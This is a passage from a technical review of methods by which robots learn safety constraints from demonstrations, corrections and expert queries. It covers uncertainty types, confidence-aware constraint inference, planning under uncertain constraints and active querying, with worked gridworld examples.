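The 15.7% figure describes the learner's ignorance. Bottom-left is either dangerous or not, and a well-chosen demonstration would show which. By contrast, if a robot has a 15.7% chance of falling on a slippery floor, that chance remains however much anyone knows about the floor. Researchers call uncertainty from ignorance epistemic and uncertainty from randomness in the world aleatoric.

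Over 100 trips, the slippery floor and the unknown cell each have an expected total of 15.7 accidents. The slippery floor will cause about 16, while the unknown cell will cause either none or 100, unless the robot notices the first accident and stays away. More demonstrations can show whether the unknown cell is dangerous, provided they come from relevant tasks, but for the slippery floor they can only measure the slipperiness more precisely.

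Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two separately. To deal with randomness, they limit the average cost of the worst runs rather than of all runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d ,$$

where $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ (conditional value at risk) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Suppose a route passes close to a hazard, and the robot slips into it on 5% of trips at a cost of 1. The expected cost of 0.05 is within a threshold of 0.1. But the worst quarter of trips has an average cost of $0.05/0.25=0.2$, so the route fails the stricter test. In most of their trials with the true constraint supplied, this rule led to fewer violations than a limit on expected cost, though it sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward.

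They measure ignorance by comparing $M$ versions of the constraint network, each with different connections switched off. For a trajectory $\tau$ whose safety $\Phi$ is in question, the measure is

$$I=\mathcal H\big[p(\Phi\mid\tau,\mathcal D)\big]-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal H\big[p(\Phi\mid\tau,\omega_m)\big],$$

where $\mathcal H$ is entropy, $\omega_m$ contains the weights of version $m$, and $p(\Phi\mid\tau,\mathcal D)$ is the versions' average prediction. If half of them are certain that $\tau$ is safe and half are certain that it isn't, the average is 50%, and $I$ takes its highest value of $\ln2\approx0.69$. If every version gives 50%, the average is again 50%, but $I$ is zero. The versions agree that the outcome is a coin toss, so there is nothing left to learn.

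Xu and Liu train the network to keep this measure low and add artificial trajectories to the data. One generator imitates the expert's trajectories and another imitates the agent's. The method labels each artificial trajectory as allowed or forbidden according to which generator produced it. In a gridworld, adding these trajectories removed some needless constraints that an older method had learned. But nobody checks the labels, so the network can become more certain about places that neither the expert nor the agent visited, without new evidence about them.

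In three gridworlds where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, the method had the lowest violation rate in all six tests and the highest reward in five. On the hardest grid, it still broke the constraint in 38% of runs when one action in a thousand was random, compared with 52% for the next best method. Such rare random moves can hardly explain so many violations, so most probably came from errors in the constraint or the policy. Xu and Liu acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory.

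### Planning a new task with a belief

A distribution over constraints is only useful if the robot can plan with it. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, mentioned earlier for its classification of states as guaranteed safe or unsafe, also covers new tasks in which some states are neither. The unknown constraint has parameters $\theta$, such as the positions of the sides of a box-shaped obstacle, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of all values that fit the demonstrations. The learner's belief is its prior $p(\theta)$, cut down to that set:

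$$b(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\mathcal F}p(\theta')\,d\theta'}\ \text{ if }\theta\in\mathcal F,\qquad b(\theta)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This rule assumes that every constraint in $\mathcal F$ explains the demonstrations equally well. In the nine-cell grid, it would leave the bottom-left cell's risk at 10%, because an expert could have gone over the top under any of the eight constraints. A robot that accepts a 12% risk would enter the cell under this rule, but not if it assumed that the expert chooses at random.

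For a new start and goal, the planner looks for the cheapest route $\xi$ that is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr(\xi\text{ safe})=\int_{\{\theta\,:\,\xi\text{ obeys }\theta\}}b(\theta)\,d\theta\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

One variant takes the safest route available, and another minimises the cost divided by the probability of safety. If cost is measured by length, a 10-metre route with an 80% chance of being safe scores 12.5 and beats a certainly safe route of 13 metres. This trade-off is sensible if a violation means a gentle bump followed by a new plan, but not if it means falling down the stairs. As the robot moves, its sensors rule out some values of $\theta$, and it plans again with the remaining values.

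The researchers first tried this on a simulated quadrotor that had one demonstration to learn from and had to carry a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of partly unknown size. No route within the time limit satisfied every possible constraint, so a planner that required such a route would have failed. The belief-based planner averaged 0.54 violations per task, compared with 1.30 for a planner that satisfied as many randomly sampled constraints as it could and 9.10 for one that avoided only the proven hazards.

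In a maze with five obstacles of uncertain size, a modified planner avoided all collisions by staying out of states from which it could not stop in time. It reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28. Staying only in areas that were safe under every possible constraint resulted in a cost of 6.29, nearly five times as high.

Both tests are real transfers, because the starts and goals were new. However, the researchers drew the true constraints uniformly from $\mathcal F$, which is the planner's own belief. The results therefore show that the planner reasons well from a correct belief, but not whether that belief would be correct about obstacles someone else had placed.

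### A constraint at a chosen level of confidence

An engineer may prefer a single constraint that is strict enough with, say, 90% confidence. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, provide one. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the share of people who would judge trajectory $\tau$ to be safe. The learner doesn't know this share, so it keeps a Beta distribution over it, with parameters $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. For a confidence level $q$, it then uses a deliberately low value:

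$$\phi^*(\tau)=\text{the }(1-q)\text{ quantile of Beta}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2),\qquad\text{so that } P\big(\phi(\tau)\ge\phi^*(\tau)\big)=q .$$

The quantities $\alpha_1-1$ and $\alpha_2-1$ act as counts of evidence for and against safety. In the simplest case, all the evidence so far is favourable:

| Pieces of evidence, all "safe" | Mean estimate | Estimate at 70% confidence | Estimate at 90% confidence |
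|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 86% | 82% | 68% |
| 20 | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 98% |

With little data, a high confidence level makes the constraint very strict, but the constraint loosens as evidence accumulates. In the actual method, a neural network produces the counts by comparing $\tau$ with every expert trajectory, and it is trained to maximize the probability of the demonstrations.

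This also gives a test for whether there are enough demonstrations. The engineer sets a confidence level and a minimum reward. If the best policy under the resulting constraint earns less than the minimum, the method reports that the data are insufficient, and the engineer collects more. However, the test can't distinguish a shortage of data from an unachievable minimum reward. If the true constraint rules out that reward, no number of demonstrations will be enough.

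Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, with 50 runs each. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on every robot except a pendulum, where all the methods did badly. At 80% confidence, the rate fell below 20% on a walking robot whether the method had 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with more demonstrations. Raising the confidence from 30% to 90% with the same data reduced both violations and reward.

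They take these violation rates as evidence that the method delivers the stated confidence, but that confidence refers to how often the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. A constraint that is too lax only where the agent never goes causes no violations, while one that is too lax at a single place on the agent's usual route can cause violations on every run. The confidence also applies to one trajectory at a time, whereas an agent searches among many and favours any that the constraint wrongly permits. If each of ten tempting routes independently has a 10% chance of being judged safer than it is, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is misjudged in this way.

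### Why the guarantee favours caution

"At least as strict as the true constraint" is a one-sided requirement. For a car that must keep its distance, it means that the learned gap is probably no smaller than the smallest safe gap, though it may be much larger. (Subramanian and colleagues mistakenly reverse this inequality in their example of a driving gap.) The guarantee limits missed dangers but not false hazards, since a constraint that forbids everything would satisfy it with certainty.

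The nine-cell grid shows how much caution this can require. After one trip over the top, these are the chances that a constraint covers every real hazard:

| Bottom cells forbidden, besides the centre | Chance that it covers every hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 57.4% |
| Any one | 70.1% |
| Any two | 84.3% |
| All three | 100% |

The learner must forbid two of the three cells to reach 80% confidence and all three to reach 90%, although each cell is 84.3% likely to be safe. A robot that judges cells one at a time and accepts a 20% risk would enter any of them, even though there is a 42.6% chance that at least one of the three is dangerous.

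This bias is reasonable if a false hazard leads to a few extra steps and a missed danger leads to a broken leg, but it adds to the excess caution described in earlier sections.

### Planning for the worst case or for the average

CoCoRL and inverse reward design both, in effect, plan for the worst case. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) argues for averaging instead. In its setting, the expert's reward is unknown, and the learner must apply it in a new environment with a known cost limit.

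Many rewards $r$ fit the expert's behaviour. Picking any one of them is, in their view, often too optimistic, while minimising the loss under the worst of them can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. They minimise the average loss instead. If $w(r)$ is the weight on each reward, the average loss of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\int w(r)\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)\Big]dr=\text{constant}-J_{\bar r}(\pi)\int w(r)\,dr,$$

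where $\bar r$ is the weighted average of the rewards, known as the centroid. The step works because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards at each step, so averaging the totals gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. The learner can therefore plan once, with $\bar r$, and still find the policy with the smallest average loss.

The same algebra applies when the constraint is a penalty. If the penalty for entering a dangerous cell is 10 points, the average penalty for entering bottom-left is 1.57 points, and the robot enters it whenever doing so saves more than that. A worst-case planner would apply the full 10-point penalty.

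With a hard constraint, however, where the limit is zero, averaging excludes everything that the worst case excludes, because a cell's average number of violations is positive if even one of the possible constraints forbids it. A limit above zero can allow a cell that the true constraint forbids. At a limit of 0.2 violations per trip, bottom-left passes with an average of 0.157, but if the cell is dangerous, the robot would violate the true constraint on every trip.

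Averages also depend on the weights. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common "neutral" choice, spreading weight evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They propose priors that treat the possible policies evenly. A similar problem arises in the nine-cell grid, where equal weight on all eight constraints gives each bottom cell a 50% chance of being dangerous.

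### What the stated confidence means in a new task

A risk estimate is calibrated if events with an estimated 15.7% chance happen about 15.7% of the time. Whether the estimate for bottom-left is calibrated depends heavily on the prior:

| Assumed risk of each bottom cell beforehand | Risk of bottom-left after one trip over the top |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 15.7% |
| 30% | 36.2% |

If the robot's prior is 10% but 30% of such cells are dangerous in the buildings where it works, then 36.2% of the cells it scores at 15.7% will be dangerous. When the demonstrations contain no evidence about an object, such as a gas hob that the old kitchen lacked, the robot's estimate is the same as its prior.

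A wrong model of the expert does more harm as the data grow. Suppose the expert goes over the top out of habit, whatever the state of the bottom row. Those trips provide no evidence about the bottom row, so the learner's estimate of the risk should stay at 10%. A learner that assumes the expert chooses at random will instead estimate 36.9% after a hundred trips.

Errors in the assumed dynamics distort the estimate in a similar way, because they change what the expert could have done under the learner's model. Xu and Liu's *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Misspecification* represents such errors as an opponent that interferes with the agent, and fits the constraint to the expert's behaviour under that interference.

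As with inverse reward design, the learner can become certain of a false rule if the true one isn't among its candidates. In the kitchen with the yellow mats, a learner without a moisture sensor can't represent the rule "avoid wet floor", and enough demonstrations will make it almost certain that an uncovered puddle is safe.

The robot can sometimes detect that it has too few candidates. In another experiment with the belief-based planner, a robot arm had learned from two demonstrations that a shelf formed a single box-shaped obstacle. While moving around the shelf, it hit an unknown box. No single obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method allowed for two, and the arm reached its goal. The arm detected the error only by hitting something, and would have missed it if the wrong candidates had happened to fit the collision.

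Few studies test calibration directly, and none described here tests a learned constraint in a new task with hazards that came from outside the learner's own belief. Subramanian and colleagues compared predicted with actual safety on 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories for each robot. Their method had a smaller calibration error than the variational method on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum, but they tested both in the same environments as the demonstrations. The quadrotor experiments used new tasks, and a comparison of predicted with actual violations supported the planner's safety probabilities, but the constraints were drawn from the planner's own belief.

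Risk estimates that are well calibrated in the source task may be poorly calibrated in a new one, because the new task changes which states matter. Suppose 95% of states are familiar and have accurate risk estimates, while the other 5% have an estimated risk of 2% and a true risk of 30%. Across all states, the average estimate is too low by only 1.4 percentage points, but if the new route runs entirely through the unfamiliar states, the average estimate along it is too low by 28 points.

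Work on a related problem is somewhat encouraging. In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues infer a distribution over an environment's dynamics from near-optimal demonstrations, including records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. They report that this distribution can indicate when transfer will succeed. Nobody has yet shown the same for a distribution over constraints.

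## Asking an expert to settle what the data leave open

In the nine-cell grid, even a hundred trips by the top route could not settle whether the bottom-left cell was dangerous, but one question to someone who knows the building can. Either answer eliminates four of the eight remaining constraints. Even an unreliable answer helps. If the probability that the cell is dangerous is 15.7% after one trip and the person is wrong 5% of the time, hearing "safe" lowers it to about 1%.

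Most questions would waste the person's time, though. Suppose the goal is bottom-middle and the robot knows that cell is safe. It should ask about bottom-left first. If bottom-left is safe, the robot takes the two-step route, and knowing about bottom-right wouldn't give it a better one. If bottom-left is dangerous, the robot needs to ask about bottom-right to find out whether the six-step route is open. Identifying both cells always takes two questions. Starting with bottom-right also always takes two, because the answer doesn't show whether the shorter route is open.

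A question is therefore worth asking only if some answer to it would change the plan. This leaves the robot with an incomplete map, so a later task may require another question, but the earlier answers remain valid.

### Which side effects to ask about

Zhang, Durfee and Singh turn this rule into an algorithm in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. In their example, a robot has to switch something off at the far end of a building, and on the way it might dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors. The robot sorts such features of the building into free (it may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

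To find which features to ask about, the robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and notes the features its plan changes. It then locks combinations of those features, plans again, and adds any new features that the new plans change. A feature that no plan changes is irrelevant, whatever the user thinks of it. With $n$ relevant features, this could require up to $2^n$ plans, but the robot can skip a combination if an earlier plan, made with fewer features locked, already leaves every feature in that combination unchanged. In the building example, this rule eliminated 11 of the 16 combinations.

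The user will answer only one query, about at most $k$ features. Let $F(\pi')$ be the unknown features that a plan $\pi'$ changes, and $\Pi(A)$ the plans that change no unknown feature outside the set $A$. The worst-case regret of asking about a set $Q$ is

$$\text{MR}(Q)=\max_{\pi'}\Big[V(\pi')-\max_{\pi\,\in\,\Pi(Q\cap F(\pi'))}V(\pi)\Big],$$

where $V$ is a plan's value and $\pi'$ ranges over plans that are best under some set of permissions and change at most $k$ unknown features. In the worst case, the user would have permitted exactly what $\pi'$ needs, but the robot asked about something else.

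For example, a robot knows a safe route of ten steps. Crossing a rug would cut it to four, moving a chair would cut it to seven, and moving a box and opening a door would together cut it to two. If the robot can ask about one feature, it should choose the rug, because the worst-case regret is three steps, compared with six for the chair. If it can ask about two, it should ask about the box and the door, because any other pair risks a regret of eight. The criterion ignores probabilities, so the robot asks about the box even if owners almost never let robots move them.

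In 1,500 random six-by-six grids with ten carpets, the algorithm matched an exhaustive search and ran faster. A greedy method did about as well when $k$ was small but fell behind as $k$ grew. When the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, random questions were just as good. A badly chosen question lowers the robot's reward but can't make the robot unsafe, because it changes only what the user has approved.

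### When the robot knows no safe plan

That algorithm assumes the robot already has a safe plan to fall back on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop this assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible.

In their small example, one route changes features 1 and 2 and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 could be a door that both routes need, and features 2 and 3 a rug on one route and a box on the other. The door is free with probability 50%, and the rug and the box with probability 60% each. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because the robot can give up at once if the door is locked. Starting with the rug or the box, which are more likely to be free, takes 2.24.

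The robot can find the door by keeping two lists. To prove that no plan is safe, it needs a locked feature in every route: {door, rug} and {door, box}. To find a safe plan, it needs a free feature in every minimal set of features that would block all routes: {door} and {rug, box}. The simpler of their two heuristics scores each feature by the share of each list that it is expected to settle:

$$h=p_{\text{free}}\times\frac{\text{blocking sets containing it}}{\text{all blocking sets}}+p_{\text{locked}}\times\frac{\text{routes containing it}}{\text{all routes}} .$$

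The door scores $0.5\times\tfrac12+0.5\times1=0.75$, and the rug and the box score 0.5 each. The heuristic isn't always right. If the door is free with probability 90% and the rug and the box with probability 10% each, the heuristic still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average, whereas starting with the rug and then the box needs 2.09. The second heuristic, which estimates how many questions remain under each outcome, gets this case right.

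Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested both on random grids with 10 to 14 carpets, and both came close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, computing the best question exactly took about 41 seconds, while the heuristics took much less time.

### Corrections over a series of tasks

A robot could also wait until it makes a mistake before learning from an expert. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that performs a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a known reward $R$, to which the person adds concerns $\theta^*$ that never change, such as courtesy to pedestrians. The agent proposes a policy. If it falls short of the best policy by more than $\epsilon$, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the right behaviour.

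The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidates for $\theta^*$ and plans with its centre $c$. Let $x_h$ and $x_a$ be the occupancy measures of the person's policy and the agent's. After a mistake, the person's policy is better under the true concerns, but the agent's was at least as good under $c$:

$$(R+\theta^*)\cdot(x_h-x_a)>\epsilon,\qquad (R+c)\cdot(x_h-x_a)\le 0 .$$

Subtracting gives $(\theta^*-c)\cdot(x_h-x_a)>\epsilon$. The task's own reward cancels, so corrections from tasks with different goals add up. The agent discards the half of the ellipsoid that fails this test and draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. With $d$ unknown numbers in $\theta^*$, each between −1 and 1, this limits the mistakes to

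$$M\le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

however long the series and whoever chooses the tasks. The agent need never identify $\theta^*$, since an error that no task exposes causes no mistakes.

The bound is loose. It allows about 680 mistakes for the nine-cell grid with $\epsilon=0.1$, and about 100 with three features instead of nine cells. But Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

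An agent that designs its own tasks does much better. In each task, the expert chooses in every state between staying there and moving to a reference state worth zero. The agent sets the task reward so that each choice shows whether $\theta^*$ in that state is above or below a chosen value. This is a binary search on all the states at once, so seven demonstrations determine every value to within 0.01, however many states there are.

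The theory covers strong preferences but not hard constraints, because $\theta^*$ is bounded and a large enough task reward outweighs it even for the person. Its limit on mistakes is reassuring about safety only if somebody reviews each proposal before the robot acts. In the more practical version of the method, the person watches the robot act and takes over from the state where it erred, so the robot may already be at the edge of the stairs.

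### Choosing what the expert demonstrates

When a person can't easily put a rule into words, the robot can ask for a demonstration and choose the task. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner picks the start and the goal. An expert taking the shortest safe path touches the edge of an obstacle, and the points of contact show where the boundary is and which way it faces. The learner fits these points with a Gaussian process, a model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty everywhere. It then samples several plausible boundaries from this model, finds the most uncertain point on each, and places the start and goal so that the shortest path should touch the boundary there.

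For a simulated wheeled robot and three obstacle shapes, this method classified at least 99.5% of test points correctly. Choosing starts and goals at random gave between 94.9% and 99.1%, with most of the errors near the boundaries. For a quadcopter, the method classified 99.2% correctly, compared with 94.2% for random starts and goals.

The method can propose a starting point with an estimated safety probability of only 30%. This is harmless in a simulator, but a human demonstrator would need to be able to refuse, and a refusal would also be informative.

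Yue and colleagues (2024) keep the task fixed and let the learner choose which states to visit. In each visited state, the learner sees what the expert would do and where the action leads. One algorithm, BEAR, treats the remaining uncertainty about each cost as a reward, so the agent seeks out what it knows least about. The other, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still turn out to be optimal. For both, the upper bound on the number of samples grows with the number of state-action pairs and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ quadruples the bound. PCSE needed the fewest samples in the gridworld tests described earlier, though it too missed the constraints that had no effect on the expert. This kind of exploration also sends the agent towards tempting, possibly forbidden states, so it should be done in a simulator.

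The learner can also change how the world responds to actions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it choose from a set of dynamics, such as mazes with different walls, and ask for a demonstration in each. The learner first works through the set in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the dynamics $P$ with the largest information gain,

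$$g(P)=\big\|\mathcal H^{\dagger/2}\,\mathcal H_P\,\mathcal H^{\dagger/2}\big\|_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the information collected so far, $\mathcal H_P$ is what a demonstration under $P$ would add, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The gain is large when $P$ would reveal a part of the reward that earlier demonstrations left vague.

They prove that, after the first phase, the loss under the worst dynamics in the set shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the set. For dynamics outside the set, the loss may include a second term that no amount of data can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal.

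In sets of 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did after 100. The full method, which used a third of its demonstrations for the first phase, caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered evenly, which showed that none of the squares within reach was worth more than another. When all the dynamics revealed the same information, active choice did not help.

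These results concern rewards, and Villin and colleagues did not test constraints. The results should also hold for a soft constraint stored as a penalty, provided that the expert sometimes enters the penalised states, as the theory requires. An expert under a hard constraint never enters the forbidden states, so the formula for information gain doesn't apply as it stands. The learner can still use the underlying idea by choosing dynamics under which the best route would cross the doubtful cell and seeing whether the expert takes it. Similarly, a learner that had seen only the heavy car approach the wall could ask for a demonstration in the light one, to find out how much of the supposed hazard came from the heavy car's brakes.

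### What each kind of feedback rules out

People can also push a robot in the right direction while it moves. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns a constraint from such corrections, using only their direction. The constraint is a weighted sum of features with $r$ unknown weights. Each correction rules out the weights under which the push would have made the robot's plan worse, taking the task and the safety margin together. It also rules out weights under which the plan was already unsafe, on the assumption that people step in before the danger.

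The robot always plans with weights from the middle of what remains, so every correction removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the candidates. If the weights the user would accept include a ball of radius $\rho$, the robot finds acceptable weights within

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\rho^r/\text{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

corrections, where $\tau_r$ is the volume of a unit ball in $r$ dimensions and $\text{Vol}(\Theta_0)$ that of the starting set. With $\rho=0.1$ and weights between −1 and 1, this is 19 corrections for three features and 276 for ten. In user studies with two simulated games and a real arm that poured water, people taught the constraint with tens of corrections. If none of the starting candidates fits, the method reports this, which few constraint learners can do.

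The nine-cell grid allows a rough comparison. The robot has seen only the trip over the top, so eight constraints are possible. Its new task is to go from left-middle to bottom-middle.

| Feedback | Constraints left | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Label: "bottom-left is dangerous" | 4 | One answer, at any time |
| Correction: a push upwards as the robot sets off for the goal through bottom-left | 6 | Somebody has to watch |
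| Stop signal as the robot enters bottom-left | 4 | Somebody has to watch, and the robot is already at the hazard |
| Demonstration of the new task | 1 or 2, or 5 if the expert finds no route | An expert has to do the task |

The push rules out so little because the person may have been objecting to the bottom-left cell or to the goal. A stop signal is more precise here only because the cells are large and the person reacts instantly. With a fast robot, a late stop would mark the wrong place as unsafe. Xie and colleagues use the stop only to halt and restart the robot, and treat everything the robot did before the stop as safe. A demonstration narrows the possibilities the most, unless the expert finds no route.

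### Wrong answers and questions nobody asks

Most of these methods treat the person's answers as final. Xie and colleagues assume only that corrections are right on average, but their algorithm permanently rules out candidate constraints after each one, so a push in the wrong direction removes the true constraint. If each push has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong push in 19 is 62%. A single wrong push may then lead the robot to report that no candidate fits.

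Repeating a question helps only with random mistakes. If a person errs at random 5% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 0.7% of the time, but someone who wrongly believes that a vase is unbreakable will give the same wrong answer all three times. Villin and colleagues show that an imperfect expert adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour.

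A question can also have no correct answer. Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that the robot has the right features and that the person understands them. In the kitchen with the yellow mats, a robot without a moisture sensor can ask only whether it may step on mats. If the person says no, the robot will treat safe mats as hazards in the next kitchen, and if the person says yes, it may step on wet ones. The 2018 paper discusses a milder case, in which the robot may open a door as long as it closes it again. Adding "may I open it if I close it afterwards?" as a separate question solves this, but somebody has to think of it, and each refinement adds to the number of plans to check.

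The hardest dangers to handle are those that never prompt the robot to ask a question. Treating unknown features as locked protects everything on the robot's list, but if no feature describes a gas leak, the robot can cause one without asking. Methods that ask where the learner is most uncertain also miss dangers, because they don't ask about cases where it is confident but wrong. The blind-spot maps described earlier help with only some of these dangers.

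Corrections and stop signals have an advantage here because the person starts them. An owner who sees the robot's arm about to knock the gas tap can push the arm away, even if the robot has no feature representing gas. The push prevents that accident, but without that feature, the robot may learn only to keep its arm out of that area.
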